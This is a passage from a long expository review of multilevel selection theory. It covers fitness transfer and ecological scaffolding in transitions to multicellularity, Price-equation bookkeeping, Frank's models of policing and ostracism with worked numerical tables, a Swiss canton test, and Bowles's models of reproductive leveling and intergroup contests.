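The proof assumes that all the cells in a population are genetically alike and leaves out defectors, which limits what it can show about conflict mediators. It therefore doesn't imply that the members of a mixed group have equal fitness, or that within-group selection is an illusion.

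### What remains of "transfer"

The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Bourrat and colleagues cite a 2014 article in which Shelton and Michod themselves called cell and colony fitness "mathematically equivalent ways of bookkeeping". Both sides also accept that counterfactual fitness can fall while group fitness rises. Bourrat and colleagues object to calling this a transfer, since a hypothetical quantity can't move. They add that biologists have no agreed way to measure counterfactual fitness. Researchers could shake the broth to stop mats from forming or engineer cells that can't form them, but nobody has established which gives the better measure.

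Michod concedes that "transfer" may wrongly suggest that total fitness stays the same. He keeps the word for the spread of altruism, which lowers the cell's fitness and raises the group's. This is a much weaker claim, because the loss and the gain can be of any size and nothing has to pass from one level to the other. Wilmsen and Kost (2026) still use the older language in *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, writing that after a transition fitness "has been exported to the higher-level unit".

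### Breaking a trade-off

To detect a transition, Bourrat and colleagues suggest looking instead for a group that escapes a trade-off that constrained its ancestors. In their model, most mutations that improve survival reduce growth, but a few improve both. The population first evolves quickly along the trade-off, and f2 falls. Later it accumulates the rarer mutations and f2 no longer has to fall, so a biologist who relied on decoupling would miss this later stage.

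In cyanobacteria, for example, oxygen from photosynthesis disables the enzyme that captures nitrogen. Some single-celled species photosynthesise by day and capture nitrogen by night. *Anabaena*, which grows in chains, does both well at the same time, in different cells.

In the *Pseudomonas* experiment, two of the 14 evolved lines tested left more mats without having fewer cells in them. Bourrat and colleagues attribute this to the genetic switch, but Hammerschmidt and colleagues reported that the switch arose in only one line, so it seems to explain one case at most. Bourrat and colleagues also acknowledge that trade-offs break in many kinds of evolution, including changes in animal body plans. A broken trade-off is therefore evidence of a transition only where groups have already formed.

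### Ecological scaffolding

Rainey, Bourrat and others have also proposed ecological scaffolding, in which the environment makes groups reproduce before the cells have any trait for it. For example, bacterial mats might form around separate reeds in a pond. When a mat sinks, cells from another mat colonise the empty reed. The mats vary, leave offspring and resemble their parents simply because the reeds stand apart. In a 2020 model of this kind, selection favours cells that grow more slowly, because their patches send out more colonists. These cells leave more descendants over the full cycle, even though they seem less fit over a few days.

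That model has two levels of selection as well as two timescales because, as Michod points out, its patches are groups, although Black, Bourrat and Rainey presented it as a shift from levels to timescales. Still, it suggests how the regular group life cycle that Michod assumes in his models could have originated.

Real organisms keep their group traits without a scaffold such as reeds, so the proposal also needs to explain what happens when the scaffold is removed. *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues, 2024) models cells in patches with limited resources. Each time a cell uses a unit of resource, it either divides or leaves for an empty patch. If its probability of dividing is a fixed trait, evolution adjusts the trait to patch size, and any effect of the scaffold vanishes when the patches change back.

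The result is different if cells respond to their neighbours. Let θ be the probability that a cell divides when alone and leaves when it has neighbours, so that 0.5 means ignoring the neighbours and 1 means perfect coordination. In patches with 100 units of resource, θ can stabilise at either 0.41 or 1. A region of lower fitness between these values keeps a population that starts at 0.5 from reaching 1. In patches with 20 units, this barrier is absent and every population evolves towards 1. If the patches stay small for long enough, the cells remain coordinated after the patches become large again.

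A new trait can therefore outlast its scaffold under three conditions. Both the old and the new trait must be stable in the original environment, the old one must be unstable under the scaffold, and the scaffold must last long enough for the population to cross the barrier. The scaffold can be permanent in some places. When Doulcier and colleagues simulated patches of different sizes side by side, coordination evolved in the smaller patches and then spread to the larger ones.

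The groups in this model are tiny, far smaller than a multicellular body. Perfectly coordinated cells live in groups of one or two, and the effect tends to disappear when groups become large.

In *Individuality Through Ecology*, Bourrat, Takacs and colleagues (2024) argue that cooperation and the control of defectors follow once groups become units of selection. This reverses the usual order, in which controlling defectors helps to create the new unit. But in the model of Doulcier and colleagues, a single cell colonises each empty patch. This one-cell bottleneck mediates conflict from the start, although the environmental scaffold produces it rather than a gene.

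### How the terms of the Price equation can mislead

The Price equation has a related problem, since its between-group term can be positive even when group membership has no effect on fitness. In 1966, George Williams gave the example of a herd of fleet deer. Suppose that fast deer leave two offspring and slow deer leave one, whichever herd they are in. One herd has eight fast deer and two slow ones, and another has two fast and eight slow. The first herd averages 1.8 offspring per deer and the second 1.2, so the equation attributes 36% of the increase in the proportion of fast deer to selection between herds. Shelton and Michod call such herds pseudo-groups, because the deer would leave just as many offspring if the herds didn't exist.

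Contextual analysis avoids this mistake. It uses a regression to separate the effect of an individual's own trait on its fitness from the effect of its group's average trait. In symbols,

w̄ Δp = β₁ Var(z) + β₂ Cov(z, q)

where β₁ is the effect of the individual's own trait z, β₂ is the effect of the group average q, and the covariance runs over all individuals. For the deer, β₂ is zero. In the earlier example of cooperators and defectors in two groups of ten, β₁ is −0.5 and β₂ is 2, the cost and the benefit of cooperating.

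This method gives the wrong result under soft selection, the earlier case in which every group has room for the same number of young. On the usual understanding, selection between groups is impossible in that case. Yet β₂ is positive, because an individual does better among cooperators, who are weaker competitors for the group's fixed number of places. The table shows the change in the share of cooperators, or of fast deer, under each method. Some rows are off by 0.001 because of rounding.

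| | Price: between groups | Price: within groups | Contextual: group | Contextual: individual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators and defectors | +0.077 | −0.046 | +0.103 | −0.071 | +0.031 |
| Fast and slow deer | +0.060 | +0.107 | 0 | +0.167 | +0.167 |
| Cooperators and defectors, equal group output | 0 | −0.049 | +0.028 | −0.076 | −0.049 |

The Price version and contextual analysis both always give the correct total, so the disagreement is about what "group selection" means. It means that groups differ in output in the Price version, and that the group affects its members' fitness in contextual analysis.

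Neither method can separate the two influences when all the members of each group are alike, as in the algal colonies. Shelton and Michod therefore subtract the change that would occur if every cell lived alone. In the example of single cells and pairs above, the derived type would be 0.1 behind if the cells lived alone but is 0.1 ahead in groups, so the effect of group living is 0.2 in its favor. The method requires knowing counterfactual fitness, which is hard to measure.

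Matthijs van Veelen objects that the Price equation is only an identity. For the same reason, it can't identify what caused a change. Shelton and Michod make a similar point about correlated traits. If dark animals survive better and also happen to be heavier, weight will covary with fitness even if it doesn't affect it. To tell whether a trait affects fitness or only covaries with it, a biologist needs an experiment or a causal model in addition to the equation.

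### Claims about mediators that survive

Michod's explanation of why a germ line spreads doesn't depend on decoupling. It compares the cooperating offspring of founders with and without the modifier over the same life cycle, which is a fair comparison. The rise in the heritability of group fitness doesn't depend on decoupling either. Removing every mention of transferred fitness from the model wouldn't change its predictions.

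Decoupling fails as a measure of how well a group controls conflict. In the *Pseudomonas* experiment, it appeared in the life cycle that rewarded lines for reliably producing defectors, whereas a mediator suppresses them. In the other life cycle, cell and line fitness rose together while smooth cells became rarer, and Hammerschmidt and colleagues thought that suppression of defectors might have begun to evolve.

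Low counterfactual fitness is also a poor sign of mediation. Yeast cells in snowflake-shaped clusters evolve an elongated shape that lets more of them pack together but would put a cell living alone at a disadvantage. These cells have come to depend on the group even though there was no conflict to mediate.

The claim that mediators shift selection from members to groups holds only in part. In the earlier example, a mediator halves the defectors' advantage and leaves the two groups' outputs unchanged. Selection against cooperators halves under both methods, from −0.046 to −0.023 in the Price version and from −0.071 to −0.036 in contextual analysis. But the group term stays at +0.077 in the Price version and falls from +0.103 to +0.090 in contextual analysis. This mediator helps cooperators by weakening selection within groups, and selection between groups does not get stronger under either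 method.

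## Policing that evolves because it pays the individual

In Michod's model, the gene for a germ line spreads because offspring tend to inherit it along with the gene for cooperation. In the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank's models, policing can spread without this link. An individual that uses some of its resources to suppress its neighbours' selfishness makes its group more productive, and its share of the extra output can exceed what it used.

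Frank published the first version in *Nature* in 1995. In *Revisiting Frank 1995* (2019), an interview for Reflections on Papers Past, he recalls coming to the problem from work on parasites. Parasites inside a host compete for its resources and can ruin them by competing too hard. Biologists already knew that near-identical cells cooperate because they are related. They also knew of cohesive groups whose members were only distantly related, but had no general explanation for them. Frank started with the simplest case, a group of replicators competing for a fixed local resource.

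### The three parts of fitness

Each individual has two traits, its competitiveness, z, and the effort it puts into policing, a. The group averages are z_g and a_g. Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, multiplies three factors to get an individual's fitness:

w = (1 − ka − dz) × [a_g + (1 − a_g) z/z_g] × [1 − (1 − a_g) z_g]

The first factor is the individual's vigour after policing and competing. Policing reduces vigour by k per unit of effort, and competing reduces it by d. The second is the individual's share of local resources. Policing divides a fraction a_g of the resources equally, and members compete for the rest in proportion to their competitiveness. The third is the group's productivity, which falls with any competition that policing does not prevent.

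In one of Frank's examples, a herder who adds animals to a shared pasture gets more of the grass but leaves less in total, so neighbours who limit the herds protect their own supply. Honeybee workers that eat each other's eggs are a different case, because their policing shifts reproduction to the queen and need not make the colony more productive.

If nobody polices and competing is free, the formula reduces to Frank's small model of competitiveness from earlier, which can be written as w = z/z_g − z. To find its resting point, Frank differentiates fitness with respect to the individual's own z, with the group average changing at a rate of r, and sets the result to zero:

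(1 − r)/z* − 1 = 0, so z* = 1 − r

At that point each member's fitness is 1 − z*, which equals r.

Now suppose that a rare mutant puts effort a into policing and competes as hard as everyone else. The average policing in its group is ra. Its share of resources doesn't change, because all the members are equally competitive, so only its vigour and the group's productivity matter:

w = (1 − ka) [1 − (1 − ra)(1 − r)] = r (1 − ka) [1 + a(1 − r)]

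Everyone in groups without policing has fitness r, so the mutant spreads if (1 − ka)[1 + a(1 − r)] is greater than 1. When a is small, this simplifies to

r < 1 − k

### Five unrelated members

A group of five unrelated members has a relatedness of r = 1/5, not zero, because each individual counts as 1/n of its own group. Without policing, their competitiveness settles at 0.8 and destroys 80% of what the group could have produced. Policing can spread among them if its cost is below 0.8.

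The table compares this group with a group of close relatives. In both groups, the mutant's policing effort is 0.1 and k is 0.3, so the mutant gives up 3% of its vigour.

| | Unrelated members (r = 0.2) | Close relatives (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness without policing | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Fitness without policing | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| Average policing in the mutant's group | 0.02 | 0.08 |
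| Productivity of the mutant's group | 0.216 | 0.816 |
| Fitness of the mutant | 0.210 | 0.792 |
| Mutant's gain or loss | +4.8% | −1.1% |

Policing adds 0.016 to the group's productivity in both cases. This is an 8% increase among unrelated members, well above the mutant's 3% loss, but only a 2% increase among relatives. Close relatives already hold back from competing, so policing can save little more. Unrelated members start with such low productivity that a small improvement is a large proportional gain.

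The condition r < 1 − k applies only to mutations of small effect. A mutant that went straight to full policing among four unrelated neighbours would spread only if k were below about 0.44, so when k is higher, policing has to evolve by small steps.

### Competition under policing

In Frank's earliest version, any population that meets the condition evolves complete policing. *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary* (Frank, 1996) shows that competitiveness rises in the process, towards (1 − r)/[r(1 − k)]. For five unrelated members and a policing cost of 0.3, that is 5.7, about seven times the level without policing. Policing prevents most of this competitive effort from doing damage, and individuals gain by competing harder for the few resources that remain open to competition.

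Such a group depends entirely on its policing. With competitiveness at 5.7, productivity would drop to zero if policing fell from 100% to about 82%. Frank compares the group to a deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure is harmless until someone brings the fish to the surface.

This extreme result depends on competing carrying no direct fitness penalty. When there is a penalty, policing and competitiveness often settle at intermediate levels. Competitiveness is low when policing is nearly complete, because competitive effort is wasted, and rises as policing weakens. It falls again when policing is very weak, because individuals need less effort to overcome it.

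### Why the strong do the policing

In Frank's 1996 model, individuals can also differ in resources for reasons unrelated to their genes, and they adjust their policing to what they have. An individual whose resources exceed the average by α polices α/k more than average. These differences are large when k is small, meaning that policing takes little from the individual. In one of Frank's examples, k is 0.1, half of each group has 7.5% more resources than average, and half has 7.5% less. The half with more resources polices twice as much as average, and the other half doesn't police at all.

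Strong members who take over the policing end up no better off, because they spend their whole surplus on it and everyone has the same fitness at equilibrium. Frank found this numerically for small differences in resources. For larger differences, he expects that individuals below some level of resources do no policing, but he has not proved it. Frank (2003) discusses two other reasons for the strong to police, which the model leaves out. Strong members can control others more easily, and they gain more from order if they do most of the group's reproducing.

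### Ostracism and second-order free riding

So far, policing has both blocked selfish acts and raised productivity. Punishment often brings the punisher no immediate benefit, so Frank's 2003 article adds a model of ostracism in which the benefit comes later. Group members interact twice. Each acts selfishly with probability z, and those who cooperate bear a cost, c. After the first round, the cooperators can expel selfish members, at a cost that rises with the number of selfish members they must deal with. In the second round, the remaining members are in a more cooperative group.

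Without ostracism, selfishness settles at 1 − r/[c(1 + r)], or at zero if cooperating is cheap enough. Let v be the weight of the second round relative to the first. Ostracism then spreads from zero if

k < v(c − r)/(1 − c)

With five unrelated members and c = 0.5, members act selfishly two-thirds of the time. If the two rounds count equally, ostracism can spread as long as its cost is below 0.6. If the second round counts only a tenth as much, the limit drops to 0.06. Ostracism never spreads if c is less than r, because members are then too cooperative for the benefits of expulsion to exceed its cost. Low relatedness favours ostracism for the same reason that it favours policing.

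In both models, a member does better within its group by cooperating and leaving the policing to others, which is called second-order free riding. In the group of five unrelated members, the policing mutant's fitness rises from 0.200 to 0.210, but the fitness of its four neighbours, which do no policing, rises to 0.216. The mutant began as 20% of its group and leaves 19.5% of the group's offspring. The policing gene spreads only because this group leaves more offspring than groups without policing.

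The general condition in Andy Gardner and Stuart West's *Cooperation and Punishment, Especially in Humans* (2004) is that punishment which directly reduces the punisher's fitness can spread only if individuals that punish more also receive more cooperation. In Frank's ostracism model, this correlation arises because punishers end up in groups with fewer selfish members. It can also arise when individuals recognise punishers and cooperate more with them. If everyone receives the same amount of cooperation whether or not they punish, punishers have lower fitness than non-punishers.

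Specialised enforcers are another possible answer to free riding. Mohlin, Rigos and Weidenholzer (2023), in *Emergence of specialized third-party enforcement*, model enforcers who also police each other, so no further group is needed to police them.

### A model with two genes

Frank's method finds where evolution should end up but doesn't track how gene frequencies change. *The evolution of competition and policing* (Brandvain and Wade, 2007) puts Frank's fitness formula into a genetic model with one gene for competitiveness and another for policing. The groups are families of full siblings (r = 1/2) or half siblings (r = 1/4), whose members mix and mate at random once they mature.

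Like Frank, they find that a gene for a little policing spreads if its cost is below 1/2 in families of full siblings and below 3/4 in families of half siblings. They also split the change in gene frequency into selection within families and selection between them. Selection within families always opposes costly policing, so policing spreads only if selection between families outweighs this. If policing is free, there is no selection on it within families, and it spreads entirely through selection between them.

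The split also reveals that relatedness has two opposite effects on policing. For a fixed level of competitiveness, a gene for a little policing spreads if

k < rz/(1 − z)

Higher relatedness makes this condition easier to satisfy. If competitiveness, z, is 0.6, policing can evolve at a cost of up to 0.75 in full-sibling families but only 0.375 in half-sibling families. But relatedness also reduces competitiveness, which leaves policing with less competition to suppress and so less benefit. Once competitiveness has evolved to 1/2 among full siblings and 3/4 among half siblings, the limits become 0.5 and 0.75, so policing can evolve at a higher cost in half-sibling families.

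Brandvain and Wade conclude that policing evolves by kin selection, as altruism does, whereas Frank had presented it as a solution for groups in which kin selection was too weak. They disagree mostly about labels, since Frank's r already includes the benefit that returns to the individual as a member of its own group. The mathematics supports both descriptions, because a mutant that polices does better than the population average but worse than its own neighbours.

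The more important difference is speed. In the genetic model, police and non-police can coexist stably, as can strong and weak competitors. New mutations can move the population on from such a mixture, but mutations for competitiveness and policing have to arise in a suitable order, and some move the population away from Frank's end point. Brandvain and Wade estimate that the time needed is on the order of the inverse square of the mutation rate, so a rate of one in 100,000 would imply around ten billion generations. This figure is very rough because useful mutations appear sooner in large populations. Still, such slow change is a good reason to expect species with the same relatedness and costs to differ widely in how much they police.

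The genetic model supports one of Frank's simplifying assumptions, that competitiveness and policing are uncorrelated. Brandvain and Wade find that selection creates no correlation between the genes for the two traits.

### What policing costs and what it restores

Brandvain and Wade kept Frank's fitness formula, so their results can't show whether the formula is realistic. In *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*, El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010) changed the formula's assumptions and concluded that policing may be harder to evolve than Frank's work suggested.

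El Mouden and colleagues first question the assumption that policing reduces an individual's fitness less when selfishness has already made the group unproductive. This assumption follows from multiplying vigour by productivity. In the table above, the 3% loss of vigour reduces the mutant's fitness by about 0.006 units among unrelated members and about 0.024 among relatives. They find that without this assumption, selection favours policing only at intermediate relatedness.

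A small change to the earlier calculation shows why. Suppose that policing costs a fixed amount of fitness, ka, however little the group produces. The mutant's gain from higher productivity is still r(1 − r)a, so policing spreads only if

k < r(1 − r)

The right-hand side is largest at r = 1/2 and falls to zero at r = 0 and r = 1. Close relatives have little competition to suppress, while individuals in large unrelated groups receive too little of the benefit. For the five unrelated members, the highest cost at which policing can start drops from 0.8 to 0.16. With k at 0.1, policing could not start in an unrelated group of more than eight, whereas in Frank's version it starts more easily in larger groups.

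The better assumption depends on the kind of cost. A risk of death fits Frank's version, because an individual in a failing group has few future offspring to lose. A fixed cost fits better when policing uses energy that the individual could have turned into offspring without the group's help. Many kinds of policing probably involve both, so Frank's threshold is best read as the favourable case.

El Mouden and colleagues next drop the assumption that policing restores everything the group would have lost to selfishness. Even if policing stops members from gaining by competing, the group may still lose the effort they put into it. Policing then never becomes complete. If it did, competing would bring no advantage and would still harm the group, so competitiveness would disappear. Policing would then lower fitness without preventing anything, and selection would reduce it.

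They also find that large groups and competition between relatives make it harder for policing to evolve. Competition between relatives acts like the earlier cap on group output, because the extra offspring of a more productive group mainly displace one another.

Their remaining result is that policing persists more easily than it starts. One possible reason, based on the fixed-cost calculation, is that competitiveness rises as policing spreads. Among five unrelated members, policing can start only if the cost k is below 0.16. When policing is complete, competitiveness has risen from 0.8 to 4, and any lapse would do so much damage that policing persists at any cost below 0.8. At a cost of 0.3, selection would favour more policing only after it had reached about 58% for some other reason. In these conditions, finding policing in a species doesn't show that it could evolve there again from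 nothing.

### A test on Swiss cantons

*A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies* (Kümmerli 2011) tested Frank's predictions on Switzerland's 26 cantons, which run their own police forces under a common criminal code. Kümmerli used crimes per head as a proxy for defection and police spending per head as a proxy for policing effort. In place of relatedness, he used a similarity index that weighted the logarithm of a canton's population and its share of foreigners equally, with small cantons with few foreigners scoring highest. The table gives the correlations for each year.

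| | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and similarity, controlling for police spending | −0.56 | −0.71 | −0.81 |
| Police spending and similarity | −0.59 | −0.53 | −0.54 |
| Police spending and crime | +0.77 | +0.74 | +0.70 |

The first two rows match the predictions that similar people restrain themselves more and need less policing. The last row has the wrong sign for the prediction that policing reduces crime. Kümmerli attributes this to reverse causation, since cantons with more crime spend more on police. Kümmerli therefore compared changes in spending and crime between 2005 and 2007. In the 16 cantons that raised spending, crime fell by an average of 3.6 offences per thousand people. In the six that cut spending, it rose by an average of 1.8 per thousand, but the margin of error was larger than the rise. The correlation between changes in spending and changes in crime was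 −0.44 (P = 0.04).

Kümmerli calls this full support for all three predictions, which is too strong. The evidence that policing reduces crime comes from 22 cantons over a single interval, when there were no standardised federal crime figures. Economists have better evidence for this effect, including studies of police deployments after a terrorist attack.

The similarity index is a bigger problem because it measures neither relatedness nor how alike people are in their willingness to cooperate. It also separates cities from the countryside. In 2009, Geneva had 453,300 residents, 39% of them foreigners, and recorded 141 crimes per thousand people. Appenzell Innerrhoden, a rural canton, had 15,700 residents, 10% of them foreigners, and recorded 27. Cities differ from villages in many ways that affect crime, such as anonymity and the number of visitors. Because the index combines population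 and foreigners in one number, it can't show whether either affects crime, or which one does.

Frank's model doesn't predict these differences. Among unrelated people, r is one divided by group size, which is less than 0.0001 even in the smallest canton, so the model predicts almost the same selfishness and policing everywhere. Kümmerli addresses this by suggesting that people evolved in much smaller societies to respond to signs of relatedness and still do, or that reputation and repeated dealings matter more in small communities. The reputation account seems at least as plausible, and it doesn't depend on Frank's model. Kümmerli warns that correlations can't establish causes and proposes laboratory experiments that would vary how similar people appear to each other and measure how much they cooperate and police.

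## Sharing rules that reduce differences within groups

In Frank's models, policing divides part of a group's resources equally, so members gain nothing by competing for that part. Custom or law can do the same. Such rules produce reproductive leveling when they narrow differences in reproductive success among group members. Most research concerns humans, who share food outside the family and often allow each man only one wife.

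In *Biology of Moral Systems*, Alexander (1987) compared large nations with insect colonies. Honeybee workers have little to compete over because they all pass on their genes through the same brothers and sisters. People nearly always insist on having their own children, so Alexander argued that nations instead reduce conflict by evening out the opportunity to reproduce, through compulsory monogamy, graduated income taxes and universal education. Monogamy matters most in his account because it reduces competition among young men, who are the most divisive members of a society and also its soldiers. He saw a parallel in the cell division that usually gives each gene an equal chance of entering an egg or sperm.

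The evidence for this argument is mostly a correlation between compulsory monogamy and large, cohesive nations. Alexander also noted that monogamy spread around the world largely by conquest. That fits the idea that leveling strengthens a group, but conquerors would have spread their marriage laws even if they had won for other reasons.

### The effect of a sharing rate

Suppose that each member of a group puts a fraction τ of its payoff into a common pot, which the group then divides equally. A member that would have had fitness w, in a group with average fitness W, ends up with

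(1 − τ)w + τW

The group average is still W, so sharing doesn't change the group's output. But it shrinks the gap between a defector and a cooperator in the same group from c to (1 − τ)c.

With τ = 0.5, the earlier example of two groups of ten becomes:

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness of a cooperator | 2.15 | 1.10 | |
| Fitness of a defector | 2.40 | 1.35 | |
| Offspring of cooperators | 17.2 | 2.2 | 19.4 |
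| All offspring | 22 | 13 | 35 |
| Cooperator share, offspring | 0.782 | 0.169 | 0.554 |

The within-group term shrinks to −0.023 and cooperators gain 0.054 instead of 0.031, as in the earlier example of a mediator that halves the defectors' advantage.

Sharing also reduces what a cooperator would gain by defecting. In group A, the gain falls from 0.3 without sharing to 0.075 when members share half of everything, and it disappears at a sharing rate of two-thirds. In a group of 100 with the same costs and benefits, it disappears only at a rate of about 97%. Even at these rates, defectors would leave more offspring than the cooperators in their own group, because the within-group term reaches zero only when members share everything.

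The general condition follows from the two-level Price equation, in which sharing multiplies only the within-group term by 1 − τ:

w̄ Δp = (b − c) Var(q_j) − (1 − τ)c E[q_j(1 − q_j)]

The ratio of the variance between groups to the variance within them is F_ST/(1 − F_ST), so cooperators increase when

F_ST/(1 − F_ST) > (1 − τ)c/(b − c)

In the example, the left side is 0.563, and sharing lowers the right side from 0.333 to 0.167. Sharing matters more when the groups are more alike. If one group had seven cooperators and the other three, the left side would be 0.190. Cooperation would decline without sharing, but sharing half of everything would raise the proportion of cooperators slightly, from 0.50 to 0.504.

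*The Co-evolution of Individual Behaviors and Social Institutions* (Bowles, Choi and Hopfensitz, 2002) also treats sharing as a tax, but gives the threshold for F_ST as (1 − τ)c/b. This is slightly too low. The Price equation gives (1 − τ)c/(b − τc), so the threshold in the example is 0.143, not 0.125.

### Groups that can grow only by taking territory

*Group Competition, Reproductive Leveling, and the Evolution of Human Altruism* (Bowles 2006) presents a later model with a different denominator. The model assumes that every territory is full, so a more productive group can grow only by taking land from another. As shown earlier, such a cap on output removes the between-group term, but contests between groups restore it.

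Let h be the probability that a group faces a decisive contest in a given generation. A group that fails dies out, and a survivor doubles in size to fill the empty territory. Let s be the difference in survival probability between a group made up entirely of cooperators and one with none. For large groups, cooperators then increase when

F_ST/(1 − F_ST) > (1 − τ)c/(2hs)

The term 2hs replaces b − c because a group now benefits from its cooperators by winning territory. In a supplement, Bowles also considers territories that are not full. The denominator then becomes (1 − h)g(b − c) + 2hs, where g ranges from 0 for full territories to 1 for no crowding. Without contests or crowding, the denominator reduces to b − c, so the two conditions are special cases of one formula.

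### How the sharing rule spreads

A sharing rule that leaves a group's output unchanged gives the group no immediate advantage. In group A, half-sharing raises the cooperators' share of the offspring from 76.4% to 78.2%. If those offspring stayed together, their output per member would be only about 1.3% higher than without the rule. Any loss from running the rule is immediate, but this benefit builds up over generations.

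Bowles and colleagues simulated 20 groups of about 20 people to find out whether the benefit could outweigh the drawback. Members inherit cooperation or defection genetically, and defectors leave about 10% more offspring than cooperators in their group. Groups inherit their sharing rate culturally, with small random changes. They also inherit a degree of segmentation, which is how often cooperators deal with other cooperators. In each generation, every group has a 25% chance of entering a contest, which the group with the higher total payoff wins. The winning group's descendants replace the losers and split at random into two groups that both keep the winner's rules.

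Sharing at rate τ lowers a group's average payoff by τ²/2. This reduction represents the weaker incentive to acquire resources that others will share. A rate of 0.5 lowers the average payoff by 0.125 units, while full cooperation raises it by one unit. A sharing rule spreads if groups that have it tend to contain more cooperators and so win more contests. Michod's gene for a germ line spreads in a similar way, but the sharing rule belongs to a whole group rather than to a cell.

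Without either institution, cooperators made up an average of 6% of the population. With both, they made up 52%. The researchers also estimated the strength of selection against cooperators within groups:

| Institutions free to evolve | Within-group selection |
|---|---|
| Neither | −0.102 |
| Sharing | −0.080 |
| Segmentation | −0.063 |
| Both | −0.055 |

Sharing alone weakened selection against cooperators by about a fifth, as expected at a sharing rate of about 0.2. More sharing would protect cooperators better, but the losses it causes rise with the square of the rate.

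Cooperation and the institutions depend on each other. When Bowles and colleagues removed all cooperators, the institutions did not evolve, because they put groups at a disadvantage and gave no benefit. When cooperators became very common, the institutions often declined. A group with few defectors needs little protection but still bears the disadvantage, so groups with less sharing and segmentation began to win contests. Cooperation then usually fell sharply, and it recovered only after the institutions had risen again by chance. Long periods with few contests also reduced cooperation.

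### Evidence from foragers

Bowles used data from recent hunter-gatherers to judge whether early humans met the condition. He based the sharing rate on how much food people shared. Among the Ache of Paraguay, people outside the immediate family of whoever obtained the food ate about 77% of the calories. Data from several other groups gave a similar figure. Bowles lowered the rate to 0.66 because researchers may be more likely to measure sharing where it is common.

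Bowles collected 13 estimates of F_ST, a measure of genetic differences between groups, ranging from 0.007 among bands of the !Kung in southern Africa to 0.170 among native Siberian populations. At the median of 0.076, without contests or sharing, the group would have to gain from cooperation more than 13 times what the cooperator lost. With a sharing rate of 0.66, about five times would be enough.

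The frequency of contests is the least certain estimate. Warfare caused about 15% of deaths among foragers in ethnographic studies, and violence caused about 13% at archaeological sites. Five foraging groups gained or lost an average of 16% of their territory per generation. Bowles converted these continual small gains and losses into an equivalent rate of all-or-nothing contests, about one every five to seven generations, and used the lower rate.

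The formulas then give the largest fraction of baseline fitness that a person can lose by cooperating if cooperation is still to spread. The table assumes that all-cooperator groups survive three-quarters of contests and groups with no cooperators survive a quarter. In groups of 32, cooperators receive a noticeable part of the benefit themselves.

| Sharing rate | Groups of 32 | Very large groups |
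|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| 0.33 | 0.027 | 0.018 |
| 0.66 | 0.052 | 0.035 |

Sharing two-thirds of everything therefore nearly triples the loss that cooperators can bear. Bowles concluded that group contests could plausibly have spread altruism with leveling, but probably not without it. He acknowledged that the calculation doesn't show that a gene for altruism exists.

### Disputes over the estimates

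Some researchers doubt that war was common before farming. Bowles acknowledged this objection in a later article, which Collins (2012) quotes in *Conflict and social evolution*. The objection matters because in very large groups the highest bearable cost is proportional to the frequency of contests. If decisive contests were a quarter as common as Bowles estimated, that cost would fall from 0.035 to 0.009 at a sharing rate of 0.66.

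The available data can't settle the question. Bowles concedes in his supplement that the excavated sites may not be typical and that skeletons rarely show whether a killer came from another group. But the counts may also be too low, because many fatal wounds leave no mark on bone. The estimate that losers suffer four times as many deaths as winners comes from wars among farmers and herders, because nobody had separate figures for foragers.

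The right value of F_ST depends on which groups fought each other. Bands that share a language and culture usually differ less than bands drawn from a wider region, so the median is too high if most contests were between close neighbours. The estimates also come from genes that selection probably doesn't affect. In Bowles's simulations, selection against altruists often increased the differences between groups for tens of generations, because altruists disappeared faster from mixed groups than from groups where they were common.

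A more serious problem with the sharing rate seems to be that food can compensate someone for a lost day's hunting but not for dying in defense of the group, except by supporting that person's children. Yet contests between groups would reward fighting more directly than any other kind of altruism. The 0.66 figure is therefore more convincing for everyday help than for war.

In a commentary quoted in Scientific American's *Love Thy Neighbor Evolved Out of Vicious Competition*, the anthropologist Robert Boyd accepted that leveling explains why human altruism lasts but questioned whether it explains how altruism began. The earlier simulations partly support this doubt. With a mutation rate of one in 100,000, cooperation took off only after 17,000 to 26,000 generations, or more than 400,000 years at 25 years per generation. Bowles and colleagues were trying to explain events in roughly the first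 100,000 years of modern human existence. They expect the wait to be much shorter in a population of more than 20 groups.

### Cultural selection of rules for shared resources

The same reasoning applies when people learn cooperation instead of inheriting it, though the relevant F_ST is then cultural rather than genetic. In *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism*, Zandee, Waring and Ringsmuth (2026) calculate both terms of the Price equation during a simulation of people harvesting a renewable resource. Some people limit their harvest to a sustainable level, and others take as much as they can. People pass their habits to their children and copy more successful neighbours, and both children and imitators count as descendants.

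The rules in this model determine whom a person fights, who may harvest nearby, and whether people monitor others' harvests and exclude those who take too much. None of them divides income. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom had found similar rules in communities that managed shared resources successfully.

When each patch of land had its own resource, selection between groups favoured restraint in 96% of the time intervals in the first half of the simulation, while selection within groups favoured it in only 12%. Selection between groups was stronger, so restraint spread, along with group boundaries, common access and monitoring. When everyone drew on one global resource, a group that held back saved resources for its competitors as much as for itself. Selection then usually opposed restraint at both levels, and every population died out.

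Sharing income narrows the differences between people by dividing what they have already produced. Common access in this model instead opens a resource to the whole group, which lets heavy users take more. Zandee and colleagues note that common access without monitoring rewards overharvesting within the group. Their simulations also begin with people already clustered into groups with similar rules, so they are more informative about how such rules can spread than about how they first arise.

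In *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, Nejad Kourki (2025) argues that cultural selection of this kind doesn't turn societies into organisms, because human groups typically don't reproduce independently. This objection doesn't affect the condition for sharing, which requires only that groups differ in output. It is more of a problem for the simulations of contests, which assume that each winning group splits into two groups with the same rules.

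### Evasion, lost output and exempt elites

Both of Bowles's models assume that everyone obeys the sharing rule, on the grounds that violators might be ostracized, but neither includes the burden of enforcing it. If defectors in the example took their share of the pot but contributed nothing, the cooperators' share would fall from 0.50 to 0.463, whereas with no sharing it would rise to 0.531. At any sharing rate, the rule helps cooperators in this example only if defectors contribute more than three-quarters of what they owe. A poorly enforced rule is therefore worse for cooperators than no rule, and enforcing it brings back the problem of who bears the burden of policing.

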